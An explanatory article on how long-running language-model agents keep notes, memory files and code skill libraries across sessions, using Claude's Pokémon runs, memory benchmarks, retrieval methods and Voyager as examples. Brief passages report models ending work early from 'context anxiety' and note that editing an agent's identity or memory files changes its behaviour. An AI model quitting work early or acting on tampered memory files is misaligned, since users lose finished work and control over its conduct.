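# Long-running language-model agents that rely on external notes and skill libraries

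## How a model with fixed weights works for weeks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, works towards a goal by choosing one action after another. The model reads a description of the situation, reasons about it in writing and picks an action. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Most agents stop after minutes or hours, but some work for days, weeks or months on a single task, such as playing a long video game, writing a large piece of software or running a small shop.

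The model's weights don't change as the agent works, and the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, far less than weeks of work produce. Developers work around both limits by having the agent keep notes, progress logs and sometimes a library of reusable code in ordinary files. The agent reads these files when the earlier work is no longer in the text the model can see.

### Weights, context window and harness

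A model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that determine what text it produces in response to its input. Training sets the weights and ordinary use doesn't change them, so an agent that has lost the same battle forty times still has exactly the weights it started with.

The model's weights stay fixed, but the text it receives changes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens that a model receives when it generates its output. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens in that set. A window of 200,000 tokens holds roughly as much as a 500-page book. Some models have windows of a million tokens, but a day of continuous work overfills even those, according to the essay *Long-running Agents*, and performance starts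 to degrade well before the window is full.

The harness is everything around the model: the loop, the tools, the standing instructions and the storage. A model on its own only turns text into more text, so the harness presses the buttons, runs the commands and saves the files. It also assembles the text the model reads, and must do this again for each call because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. One pass of the loop is a step, and a session is a stretch of work that begins with a fresh context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness can end the session or use compaction, in which the model summarizes the older text and the harness replaces that text with the summary so that work can continue.

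### One pass through Claude Plays Pokémon

A public example of such a harness went live in February 2025, when David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s Game Boy game in which the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and sends them into battle. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey explained the purpose as finding out how Claude handles work over a very long period. (A later Claude model finished the game in May 2026.)

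The first version of the harness began each step by assembling a prompt from the tool definitions, the standing instructions, the agent's notes (called the "knowledge base" on the stream), the latest summary, and the record of recent steps, which ended with a screenshot of the game. Because the model read pixel graphics badly, the harness also took information directly from the game's memory and overlaid it on the screenshot: the player's coordinates, money, and badges, the health of each creature, and the squares the player could walk on.

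The model then reasoned, often for several paragraphs, and called one of three tools. The first pressed buttons, singly or in sequence. The second took a pair of coordinates on the visible screen, worked out a path and walked the character there. The third added, edited or deleted entries in the notes, which had sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory. The harness executed the call and returned the result, with a new screenshot if the game had advanced.

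In Cerulean City, one of the game's early towns, the agent had noted that it was at the entrance of the Pokémon Center, where creatures recover their health, and that its Pikachu was down to 10 of 36 health points. It planned to go in, but it was standing in front of somebody's house. It tried to enter and nothing happened. A few steps later the model worked out the mistake, because the failed attempt was still in its context window. If the attempt had dropped out of the window by then, only the incorrect note would have been left.

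After every step, the harness checked the length of the record. If it exceeded a set number of turns, the harness had the model write a detailed summary of recent progress, cleared the record and put the summary at the start of the new one, leaving the notes unchanged. A second copy of the model then checked the notes for contradictions, stale entries and gaps, and passed its comments to the player. Finally, the harness saved the game, the notes and the record, and the loop resumed.

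Hershey has changed this arrangement many times. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an early assessment of the stream, the second attempt was abandoned at 35,000 steps, and the agent then got short-term and long-term text files that it could edit and archive. Later versions dropped the reviewing copy and let the model queue more button presses in one step. Step counts from different versions therefore do not measure the same amount of play. They are even harder to compare with a coding agent's step counts, because a coding agent's step might be a single command.

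### Five hundred windows

An agent on a long run can see only a small part of its own history at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average step takes up 2,000, counting the screenshot, the reasoning and the result. The window then holds 100 steps, so a run of 50,000 steps fills about 500 windows. That run produces 100 million tokens, and the model can see at most 0.2 percent of them at any moment. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* put the pace of the early stream at about 12,000 steps in 48 hours, or 250 an hour. At that pace, a window of 100 steps would last 24 minutes.

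The real number of steps per window is lower, because instructions, tool definitions, the summary and notes also take up space. If *W* is the size of the window, *F* the space this fixed material takes up and *c* the number of tokens each step uses, then (*W* − *F*)/*c* steps fit. With 20,000 tokens of fixed material, the example drops from 100 steps per window to 90, and the run needs about 556 windows. Longer notes leave room for fewer steps. A window of a million tokens would reduce the original 500 windows to 100, but the model would still lose earlier context about 100 times.

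What gets across depends on whether the harness compacts the old text or simply starts a new session.

| | After compaction | After a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Instructions and tools | The harness supplies them again | The harness supplies them again |
| Recent screenshots, reasoning and actions | A summary takes their place | Gone from view |
| Notes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
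| The saved game, or the code on disk | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Compaction keeps at least a summary of the history, but Anthropic described a drawback in a March 2026 article on harness design. Some models started wrapping up their work too early as they neared what they took to be the end of the window, behavior the company calls "context anxiety". This can persist after compaction, which leaves the same agent running on a shorter history. Clearing the window completely eliminates the behavior, but the next session then needs a written handoff with enough detail to continue the work. Anthropic has elsewhere compared such handoffs to work on a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

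Summaries can also lose old facts over a long run, because each one is written from a context window that holds the more distant past only as the previous summary. An old fact therefore has to survive every compaction. If it had a 99 percent chance of surviving each one, independently, its chance of surviving 499 would be 0.99^499, or about 0.7 percent. A line in a file stays until the agent edits or deletes it, but it helps only if it was correct when written and is in the window when the agent needs it. The early Pokémon harness met the second condition by loading all the notes at every step, which becomes impractical once an agent has hundreds of files.

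### Notes and the other ways of carrying knowledge

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) defines "memory" as the knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. The definition excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and compaction, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026) explains that the remembered knowledge sits in separate storage, where Claude can read it in later sessions.

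The differences are easiest to see with one piece of knowledge, such as a route through a cave an agent has just found after hours of wandering.

To put the route into the weights, a developer would have to train the model further on the record of the run. The model might then follow the route without reading anything, and with enough such examples it might get better at navigating caves in general. This training is the closest equivalent to human practice, but the agents described here don't receive it during a run.

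An agent can repeat successful steps while they are still in its context window. This counts as learning, because the model behaves differently than it would have an hour earlier, but it takes no training and lasts only as long as the steps stay in the window.

Compaction may keep the fact that the agent crossed the cave and reached the next town, but a summary tends to drop the turns it took, since the agent has no immediate use for them once it is through. Anthropic's developer documentation accordingly treats compaction and memory as separate tools. It also describes a more limited tool that clears old tool results the agent could fetch again, keeping only a record of each call.

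If the agent writes the route into a file, any later session can use it, even weeks afterwards, and so can a different model. A person can also open the file and correct it. But somebody or something has to decide that the route is worth writing down before anyone knows whether the agent will need it again.

The basic designs date from 2023. Generative Agents (Park et al.) gave each of 25 simulated townspeople a running log of observations, from which the program retrieved entries by recency, importance and relevance. In Reflexion (Shinn et al.), an agent wrote down why an attempt had failed and read that note before the next one. MemGPT (Packer et al.) let the model move text in and out of its context window, an idea borrowed from operating systems, which move data between a small fast memory and a large slow one. Voyager stored working code instead of sentences.

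### Sleeping and waking

The Pokémon agent plays more or less without a break. Many agents that "work for months" do nothing of the kind. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers from November, describes an agent that spends most of its time asleep, using no tokens at all. An event wakes it: a message from a user, a scheduled time, a signal from another program. The harness opens a session, the loop runs until the task is done, the agent saves information about what happened, and it goes back to sleep. (Anthropic calls each such stretch a "run" and reserves "session" for the transcript in which it takes place.)

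Much of the engineering deals with how events wake the agent. If every source of events called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Anthropic's guide therefore recommends an inbox. Every source adds its events to a durable list, usually a database table, and a background worker takes them from the list and starts the agent. The guide lists four other parts that surround the loop: timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox for delivering work to the user. It attributes the recent revival of such agents to models with better judgment and to falling costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with 40 percent less on typical work.

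Agents need a separate way to recover from a crash in the middle of a run. Anthropic's engineers have described a design that keeps the session log outside the harness. When the harness fails, a new one starts, fetches the log and resumes from the last recorded event. This lets the agent continue its work but does not make it any better at it.

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes the cycle in everyday use. Five times a day, a Mac mini starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on eight of Holloran's code repositories. The agent sorts through reported problems, repairs failing automated checks and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. It then submits the changes to Holloran, who reviews and merges them, and the next session picks up whatever has changed. Over five months that comes to about 750 sessions. Much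 of what carries over between sessions is in the repositories rather than in notes. Each new session can see the state of the work from the code, the open requests and the merged changes, much as the Pokémon agent can from the saved game.

### Can notes stand in for learning on the job?

In late 2025, a viewer who had watched much of that year's Pokémon stream compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and constantly writes notes to keep track of life. The viewer found that the agent could perform almost like a human player when its notes were good, but that one wrong assumption in them could delay it for days. The viewer expected later Claude models to have the same limits unless developers found a better solution to memory.

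The comparison is a good one, except that people with this kind of amnesia can often still learn motor skills through practice, even if they do not remember practising, and a model with fixed weights has no equivalent ability. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* made the related point that moving around soon becomes automatic for ordinary players, so the one spot where they keep failing stands out, whereas Claude takes as long over each move as it did at the start. In other respects the model is far better off than the patient, because it can read a book's worth of notes in moments and begins with more general knowledge than any new employee.

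How much an agent with fixed weights can improve over weeks depends on how much of what a person learns from months in a job can be written down, found again at the right moment, and acted on by a model that doesn't remember the work. This affects how much harm an agent could do as well as how useful it could be. If notes are enough, an agent could get steadily better at fraud or break-ins without anyone retraining it. If they aren't, more time on the task would help much less.

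Completed tasks alone cannot show whether an agent is learning from its notes, because a capable model may complete most of its work without improving. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) proposes a more direct test. The agent runs beside an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, to see whether the one with notes becomes more accurate, cheaper to run or less dependent on human help as familiar work recurs.

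## What the agent writes down

Notes can help an agent only if they contain something the next task needs, but the agent has to choose what to write before it has seen that task. Anthropic opens its article on agent memory with Kierkegaard's remark that people understand life backward but have to live it forward, and reports that its engineers faced a similar problem when they designed memory for Claude.

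Every note is a prediction about what a later session will need. An agent that writes down a rule predicts that the same pattern will come up again, and one that writes down a checked fact predicts, according to 机器之心, that a later session will need to use the fact directly without checking it again.

A note is wasted if nobody ever needs it. One such note adds little to what the model reads. Suppose it is 50 tokens long, the harness loads it at every step, and the model reads 100,000 tokens per step in total. Over 10,000 steps, the note adds 500,000 tokens, as much as the model reads in five steps. Four hundred such notes would add as much as the model reads in 2,000 steps, a fifth of the whole run.

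The agent can also fail to write down something it later needs. How much this matters depends on how hard the information is to find again. Looking up a price in a shop takes a moment, but finding a way through a cave may take hours. Lorica therefore advises storing what is hard to rediscover, and for business agents would put verified fixes and hard-won lessons ahead of conversation histories. Information missing from the notes may still be recoverable. 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, points out that the full record of a session can serve as evidence of what the agent originally observed. If the harness keeps that record, the agent can search it in a later session, but it first needs some reason to look.

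### Six kinds of content

Most of what agents write down falls under six headings. The examples below come mainly from notes that Claude models wrote while playing *Pokémon Red*.

| Content | Example | How the agent could recover it without a note | What makes it wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | The player's money and position | By looking at the screen | Almost any action |
| Facts about the world | A basement wall with no gap along 20 squares | By walking the wall again | Little, if it was right to begin with |
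| Tested rules | Knock out a Bellsprout quickly, before it can use its sleep attack | By losing to one again | Cases the test did not cover |
| Plans | How to fight the next gym leader | By working it out again | Progress, or a change of goal |
| Failures | A door that did not open | By trying the door again | A new item or ability |
| Instructions to itself | When to read or edit which file | By setting new ones | A different harness or model |

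The headings overlap. A note about a failure becomes a rule once the agent has worked out the cause and tested that explanation, and a plan usually contains some facts. The agent's instructions to itself have the widest effect, because they can change how later sessions handle all the other notes.

Agents outside games also write these kinds of notes, and others. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) tracks three agents that ran on the chat platform Discord for 22 days in February 2026. They made 707 edits to text files in 335 sessions, and the files included research essays, daily logs and task systems. Only 71 of the edits were to the main memory file. The agents also kept files that defined their identity, which are a kind of instruction to themselves, and someone later tried to take that identity away from them. Anyone who can edit such a file can change how the agent behaves in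 every session where it reads the file.

### 413 files against nine

Anthropic's *Pokémon Red* experiment illustrates good and bad choices about what to record. Each model began the game with a memory folder that it could read and edit. After about 10,000 steps, Anthropic compared the folders of Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and the much newer Claude Fable 5. 机器之心 reports the contents in detail.

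| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 9, plus a top-level file |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| What the files covered | Each battle, each item picked up, each character met | Goals and plans, routes, game mechanics |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

(A player earns a badge by beating a gym leader. The game has eight, so they are a rough measure of progress.)

Sonnet 3.7 took notes as if anything might turn out to be useful. It made a new file for every battle, item and character, averaging one file every 24 steps and fewer than two files per folder.

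Fable 5 wrote down only what the game would not show it anyway. The game provides the player's money and position at every turn, so Fable 5 had no need to record them. It had to work out strategies itself, and would lose them with its context window unless it saved them. Its top-level file, global.md, held the current goal, plans written in advance for gym battles, and its own rules for using its memory. It also had two folders. The "locations" folder held directions for particular routes, and the "gameplay" folder held what the model had worked out about the game's mechanics.

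One entry was about Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch. After seven balls in a row had failed, Fable 5 added pauses between menu steps, and the next ball worked. It then wrote a rule to do the same whenever more than three balls fail. The note has the right form, with a condition, an action and a result, but the evidence for it is thin. If each ball had a one-in-three chance with or without the pauses, seven misses in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time, and the eighth ball would still succeed one time in three. The pauses may have helped, but one success isn't enough to show that, so even the better folder contained a rule that might have no effect.

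### Why records of a changing state go stale

Sonnet 3.7's records had a different problem. They went out of date as the game progressed. A file about a battle might list each creature's level and health and the number of potions left. The next battle changes most of those values, but the game doesn't update the file. The same value may also appear in several files. If five files list a creature's level, and the agent has a 90 percent chance of correcting each one, it corrects all five only 59 percent of the time.

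As the records aged, Sonnet 3.7 spent more effort searching its memory and less on playing. At around 10,000 steps it began building its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and did not move in the game. The repeated creation of "main" folders is more telling than the 17 lost steps, which were trivial in a run of that length and would have taken about four minutes at the pace of the early stream.

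Outdated notes can be worse than no notes. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory, and so no old answers to rely on, scored 0.31.

Some state is still worth recording because the agent can't look it up later. The current goal, for example, changes as the game goes on but never appears on the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 kept a small set of notes on its current goal and next steps, revised them as it played, and finished the game. Similarly, a shop's agent that has promised a customer a refund needs to write that down if no other system records the promise. Before recording state, an agent does best to ask whether a later session could look it up, and who will correct the note when the state changes.

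### Fewer files are not the explanation

An earlier comparison in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) suggests that writing less doesn't always help an agent, despite the file counts of 413 and nine. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only 31 files and was still in the second town, before the first badge. Sonnet 3.7 had got further in fewer steps, with thirteen times as many files.

Sonnet 3.5 chose poorly what to record, treating its memory as a transcript and copying down what the game's characters told it. Two of its files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, both noting that Weedle is poisonous and Caterpie isn't. This is correct and will never go out of date, but a model trained on a large part of the internet probably knows it already, so writing it down was unlikely to help.

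At the same step count, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges. In one file it recorded lessons from its failures, including the Bellsprout rule, a reminder to clear out the bag before a dungeon because it holds only 20 items, and the note on the basement wall. For the wall, Opus 4.6 recorded the floor, the row, the range of squares it had checked and the step at which it had confirmed the result, so a later session could tell which squares it didn't need to try again.

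Neither comparison shows how much the notes contributed to the better results. Early Claude models often couldn't tell a door from a wall in the game's graphics, and later ones see and plan better, so Fable 5 might well have won more badges than Sonnet 3.7 even without notes. A large folder may be a result of bad play as well as a cause of it, because an agent that keeps getting lost has more failed attempts and chance meetings to write about.

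Results from the public stream can't answer the question either. A commenter on *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* notes that earlier versions of Claude's harness limited the memory files and gave more hints, and that *Pokémon* is too long and expensive to run as a rigorous benchmark.

A cleaner experiment would run Fable 5 twice from the same saved game, once with Sonnet 3.7's 413 files and once with its own nine, so that any difference would come from the notes. Anthropic did something close to this on a small scale when it corrected one wrong location in a folder and let Claude continue playing. Comparing one model with and without a memory folder tests only whether notes help at all. Anthropic found that adding a folder raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4 to 67.2 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information.

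### What happened when Anthropic set the rules

If some choices about what to record are better than others, a developer might write the good ones into the agent's instructions. Anthropic tested this on a database task from Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for agents that use memory over a series of problems. Claude answers a question by querying a database, receives the correct answer, and can then write a note before the next question. Every question starts a new session, so only the files in the memory directory carry over. 박정환 reports that Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it.

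At first, Anthropic only told the models that they had a memory folder. According to 机器之心, both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 improved markedly with just that. Anthropic then added specific rules, one at a time, and measured how much of the benefit of memory remained under each. When the rule was to record only failures, both models lost most of that benefit.

The rule to record only failures limits what the agent can learn from its notes, because a failure only rules something out. Suppose the agent needs to know which of 20 database columns holds the date of sale. A note that one column is wrong raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 20 to 1 in 19, whereas a note of the right column removes the need to guess. Opus 5's own entries mostly contained rules with the reasons for trusting them, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about pitfalls. Recording only failures would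 keep the warnings and discard much of the rest. It would also give the agent less to write as it improves, because correct answers wouldn't be recorded. Anthropic's result doesn't establish that this is why the scores fell, but the explanation fits what the models wrote without such an instruction.

More specific instructions did help an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often failed to check its guesses about why an answer had been wrong and frequently did not open its notes. Its score nearly doubled when Anthropic told it to read the files before answering and then to test its guesses explicitly. (Lorica reports scores of 0.364 and 0.641 for what appears to be the same test.) These instructions added steps the model had been skipping and did not restrict what it recorded, whereas the failures rule removed useful content from the notes of models that were already choosing well.

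Anthropic now tells its strongest models only to write a note when someone asks them to remember something or when something is clearly worth keeping, and leaves the rest to their judgment. That is a reasonable reading of the test, although the test covered only two models on one kind of task. A company legally required to keep every customer complaint would still need a fixed rule.

### One event, two notes

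The Pokémon agent's mistake in Cerulean City, where it took a house for the Pokémon Center and could not get in, shows how much depends on the wording of a note. A poor note of this event might read:

> At the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City. Pikachu has 10/36 health. The door does not open.

The position will be out of date as soon as the agent moves, and the harness displays Pikachu's health at every step anyway. The last sentence is the most harmful because it attributes a real failure to the wrong building. In a later session, the agent could conclude that it can't heal in Cerulean City and walk back to an earlier town.

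A better note, with made-up coordinates and a made-up step number, might read:

> In Cerulean City, the door at (14, 9) belongs to a house. I tried it at step 4,210, thinking it was the Pokémon Center, and nothing happened. I haven't found the Center yet, and I haven't checked the east side of town. I should identify a building before trying its door.

This version is longer, but most of it will stay true after the agent moves. It separates what happened from what the agent had believed, and it suggests where the next session could look. The final sentence is an instruction based on a single mistake, so the agent should trust it less than the location of the house. Once the agent finds the Center, it should replace most of the note with the Center's coordinates, because later sessions will have little use for the list of wrong doors.

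## How notes get back to the model

The model can use a note only when its text is in the context window, and there are three ways to put it there. The harness can load the note at the start of every session, the agent can open or search the files itself, or the harness can compare stored notes with the current situation and insert the most similar ones. An agent can combine these methods, and developers also use them for skills.

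### Loading notes at the start

If the harness loads a note into every session, the agent doesn't have to search for it or even know that it exists. Preloading is therefore the most reliable route, but it also has the strictest size limit. Claude Code keeps its automatic notes in a folder with a main file called MEMORY.md and, according to 机器之心, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of that file.

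In English text, 25 KB is roughly 6,000 tokens, or 3 percent of a 200,000-token window, and the model rereads them at every call. Spread over 200 lines, 25 KB leaves only about 125 characters per line, which is enough to name a topic and the file that covers it but not to explain much. MEMORY.md therefore works as an index, and the details go into other files that the agent has to open.

Because of the cutoff, a note's position in the file matters. An agent that adds each new lesson at the bottom will eventually write below line 200, where nothing loads automatically. An outdated entry on line 3 will still load in every session, so someone has to keep the top of the file short and current.

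A mistake in a preloaded note also reaches every session, including sessions where the note is irrelevant. Loading a note doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. Claude Code's documentation warns that the model follows longer instruction files less closely.

### Leaving the agent to look

Notes on disk take up no space in the context window until the agent opens them, so a folder can grow far beyond what any window holds. But the agent has to decide to look for a note, and then list the files, search for a word or follow a link from the index. Each of these actions takes a tool call and some time.

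Models differ greatly in how often they read their notes without being told to. In the database test that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering in about 90 percent of cases, while Sonnet 4.6 did so in fewer than half. If reading the notes raised the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, a model that read them 45 percent of the time would gain 9 points on average, and one that read them 90 percent of the time would gain 18.

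The prompt that nearly doubled Sonnet 4.6's score included instructions to test its guesses as well as read its notes, so reading alone may not account for the gain. The need to check the notes was also fairly obvious in this test, because every question concerned the same database. An agent running a shop has fewer cues that a six-week-old note about a supplier is relevant to the price it is about to set.

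*Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resumes a hotel booking after earlier sessions have settled the budget and the meeting arrangements. The new instruction doesn't repeat these details. The agent may never search its notes, or it may search for the hotel and miss the budget because its query didn't mention money. Even when it searches well, each search delays the booking.

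### Retrieval by similarity

The harness can take the decision to search away from the agent by running a search automatically. The usual method relies on an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The harness computes an embedding for each note when the agent saves it, and another for the current situation or question. It then ranks the notes by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows in space:

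cos(*q*, *n*) = (*q*₁*n*₁ + *q*₂*n*₂ + … + *q*ₖ*n*ₖ) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*n*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the query, *n* is the embedding of the note, and ‖*q*‖ is the length of the arrow *q*, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose the Pokémon agent is back in Cerulean City, and the harness searches for "Pikachu has 10/36 health in Cerulean City, where is the Pokémon Center?" Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no plain meaning, but this example uses just three, which measure how much a text is about Cerulean City, about healing and about buildings. The query's embedding is (2, 2, 1), and its length as a vector is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3.

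| Note | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| At the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City. Pikachu has 10/36 health. The door does not open. | (2, 2, 2) | 0.96 |
| The Pokémon Center in Pewter City restores health. | (0, 2, 1) | 0.75 |
| Cerulean: red roof at (20, 6), nurse inside. | (1, 1, 3) | 0.70 |
| Cerulean's gym leader uses water types. | (2, 0, 0) | 0.67 |

The top note's sum is 2×2 + 2×2 + 1×2 = 10, and dividing by 3 × √12 gives 0.96. The note that would solve the problem ranks third. If the harness inserts only the top two, the agent reads that the local Center won't open and that Pewter City has another, so it may well set off for Pewter City.

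The false note ranks first because the agent wrote it in the same situation and in almost the same words. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether the note is true, how old it is or whether it would change what the agent does next. Also scoring recency, as Generative Agents did, would help here if the correct note were newer.

Limiting how many notes a search returns causes trouble even when every note is correct. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave four GPT-5-class models a six-turn task about a trip, with a context window too small to hold the five facts they would need at the end. The models recalled none of these facts without a store of notes and an average of 3.6 to 4.8 with one, depending on the model. Every fact they missed was in the store, but the agents saved up to 17 items and searched only once per run, and each search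 returned eight.

Duplicates had been taking up places among the eight. When the harness began checking each new item against the store and blocking near-copies, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, although the agents searched exactly as before. (Having the model restate all five facts in every reply also worked, but by turn 25 it cost more than the store did.)

### Searching files against standard retrieval

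Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, compared automatic retrieval with file search on much longer histories. Their benchmark, from May 2026, has 451 questions about particular websites, including a shop, a forum and an office system, and draws on records of agents working on them. The questions cover five abilities:

- static state recall, such as remembering what is on a page and where;
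- dynamic state tracking, or knowing what an action will change;
- workflow knowledge, meaning the steps of common tasks;
- environment gotchas, the recurring problems of a particular site;
- premise awareness, or noticing that a question assumes something that is true elsewhere but not here.

The shorter histories contain 100 recorded runs and about 25 million tokens. The longer ones contain roughly 500 runs and 115 million tokens, enough to fill a 200,000-token window 575 times. Each memory system reads the records one by one, then receives a question and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from that evidence for every system. In a preliminary test, the best frontier model scored only 14.1 percent without any history, so general knowledge alone is not enough to do well.

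| Method | Accuracy, shorter histories | Accuracy, longer histories | Delay per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 s |
| The same, with added notes on each run | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 s |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 s |
| Codex | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 s |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 s |

AgentRunbook-R has a model write several queries and run them against separate collections of excerpts, events and notes. On its own, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives the records as files and searches them. AgentRunbook-C gives Codex instructions, an overview of the files and a script for inspecting them.

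File search was far more accurate than standard retrieval but hundreds of times slower. Part of the difference may come from the models, because the coding agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and AgentRunbook-R ran on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Another preliminary test suggests that working with files also matters. GPT-5.4-mini answered 65.3 percent of the questions correctly when Wu and colleagues gave it the right records directly. It answered 89.7 percent correctly when it ran as Codex, with the same records in files and more reasoning effort.

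Even with the right record, the agent got only 51.7 percent of the gotcha questions right. In these questions, the agent sees a screenshot and a message from an inexperienced worker who has run into trouble, and it has to recognize the cause.

The benchmark also gives some evidence that notes become more useful as the history grows, but don't replace the original record. Without its notes, AgentRunbook-R's accuracy fell by less than a point on the shorter histories, but from 57.0 to 49.9 percent on the longer ones. Removing the raw excerpts reduced accuracy more, to 42.3 percent on the shorter histories and 33.5 percent on the longer ones.

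The test sends each question to the memory system, so an agent cannot lose points by failing to check its notes.

### Delay, energy and late notes

A search that takes two minutes is acceptable once at the start of a day's work. The early Pokémon agent took about 14 seconds per step, so running such a search at every step would have made it roughly ten times slower.

Khan and Lipizzi give a formula for how often an agent can afford to search. If memory may use at most a share *β* of the total time, a step of reasoning takes *r* seconds and one lookup takes *c* seconds, the agent can make

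*β*/(1 − *β*) × *r*/*c*

lookups per step. A round trip to a database in the cloud takes about 110 milliseconds, and computing the query's embedding over the network takes another 200 to 400. With *c* at 0.312 seconds, one-second steps and a 10 percent share, the agent can afford 0.36 lookups per step, or about one every three steps. At the Pokémon agent's pace it could afford five. Keeping both the store and a small embedding model on the agent's own machine cuts a lookup to about a tenth of a millisecond, and the limit rises to some 950 per step, far more than any agent needs.

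Putting the whole history in the context window instead is slow, and the window limits how much history fits. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this approach in *Agent Memory* at about 38 seconds per question with histories of around 360,000 tokens. Mem0, a system that condenses conversations into short facts, took less than 0.1 seconds. Across the memory systems they ran on identical hardware, the wait before an answer began ranged from 0.10 to 22.6 seconds.

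A memory system that answers quickly may still take a lot of time and energy to build, which is worthwhile only if it improves results enough. In one test, Mem0 took four hours to build its memories and answer 300 questions, and Letta, which follows the MemGPT design, took more than 14. Letta made 18,394 model calls, used about 4.3 kilowatt-hours and got 27.7 percent of the answers right. BM25, a decades-old method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, finished in 16 minutes, used about 0.16 kilowatt-hours and got 47.0 percent right. However, many of the tests in the wider suite reward exact matches, and Omri and colleagues found that BM25's lead shrank or disappeared on harder kinds of question.

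Slow construction can also make a note arrive too late. When the researchers replayed sessions five seconds apart without waiting for the memory to update, five of the systems hadn't made the previous session's notes available before new sessions began. An agent like Holloran's, which starts five sessions a day, has hours between sessions for its memory to update, but a busy customer-service agent might not.

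### Tying a note to an event

Searching more often helps. Zhuang and colleagues added extra searches to two existing memory systems at points where the task called for personal information. Scores on a set of simulated office and social media tasks rose from 29.5 to 35.3 percent with one system and from 36.5 to 39.1 percent with the other. However, retrieval added roughly twice as much text to the model's input as before, and the tasks took 82 and 92 percent longer.

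The paper's own system, MemSidecar, has a mode called Hooks that avoids most of this searching. When the harness saves a note, a model also writes a small program that checks for the situation in which the note applies. For a note about running the tests before deploying a project, for instance, the program checks for deployment commands, and the harness inserts the note before such a command runs. Hooks scored 41.2 percent and took 82.5 seconds per task, compared with 147.3 seconds for the better of the two existing systems without extra searches. A second mode, which predicts at the start of a task what the agent will need and fetches it in the background, scored 44.3 percent and took 109.7 seconds.

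A hook could insert the Center's coordinates whenever the agent is in Cerulean City and one of its creatures is below half health, however the other notes are worded. The hook would not help an agent that needs the Center for another reason, such as swapping creatures at the computer inside, unless the model had included that case when it wrote the check.

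## Skill libraries that store working code

Hooks use code to retrieve notes, but an agent can also store an action as a program and rerun it later, instead of working out the steps from a written description each time. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, established this approach. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the agent around GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. The agent stored everything it learned in a library of JavaScript functions.

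In *Minecraft*, the player starts with nothing in a randomly generated landscape, digs up blocks and combines them into tools. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron ore, and diamonds require an iron one. Later tasks therefore include earlier ones, which makes the game a good fit for a library of reusable code.

### How Voyager worked

Voyager did not press keys or look at the screen. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each task, and Mineflayer, an open-source tool for controlling *Minecraft* characters from JavaScript, carried it out. In simplified form, the loop was:

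```
library = empty
repeat:
    task = next task, given state and past results     (GPT-4)
    repeat up to 4 times:
        skills  = the 5 closest programs in the library
        program = code for the task, given state, skills
                  and feedback from the last try       (GPT-4)
        run program in the game
        passed, critique = does the new state
                           satisfy the task?           (GPT-4)
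        if passed: leave this inner loop
    if passed:
        text = description of program                  (GPT-3.5)
        store program under the embedding of text
        record task as completed
    else:
        record task as failed
```

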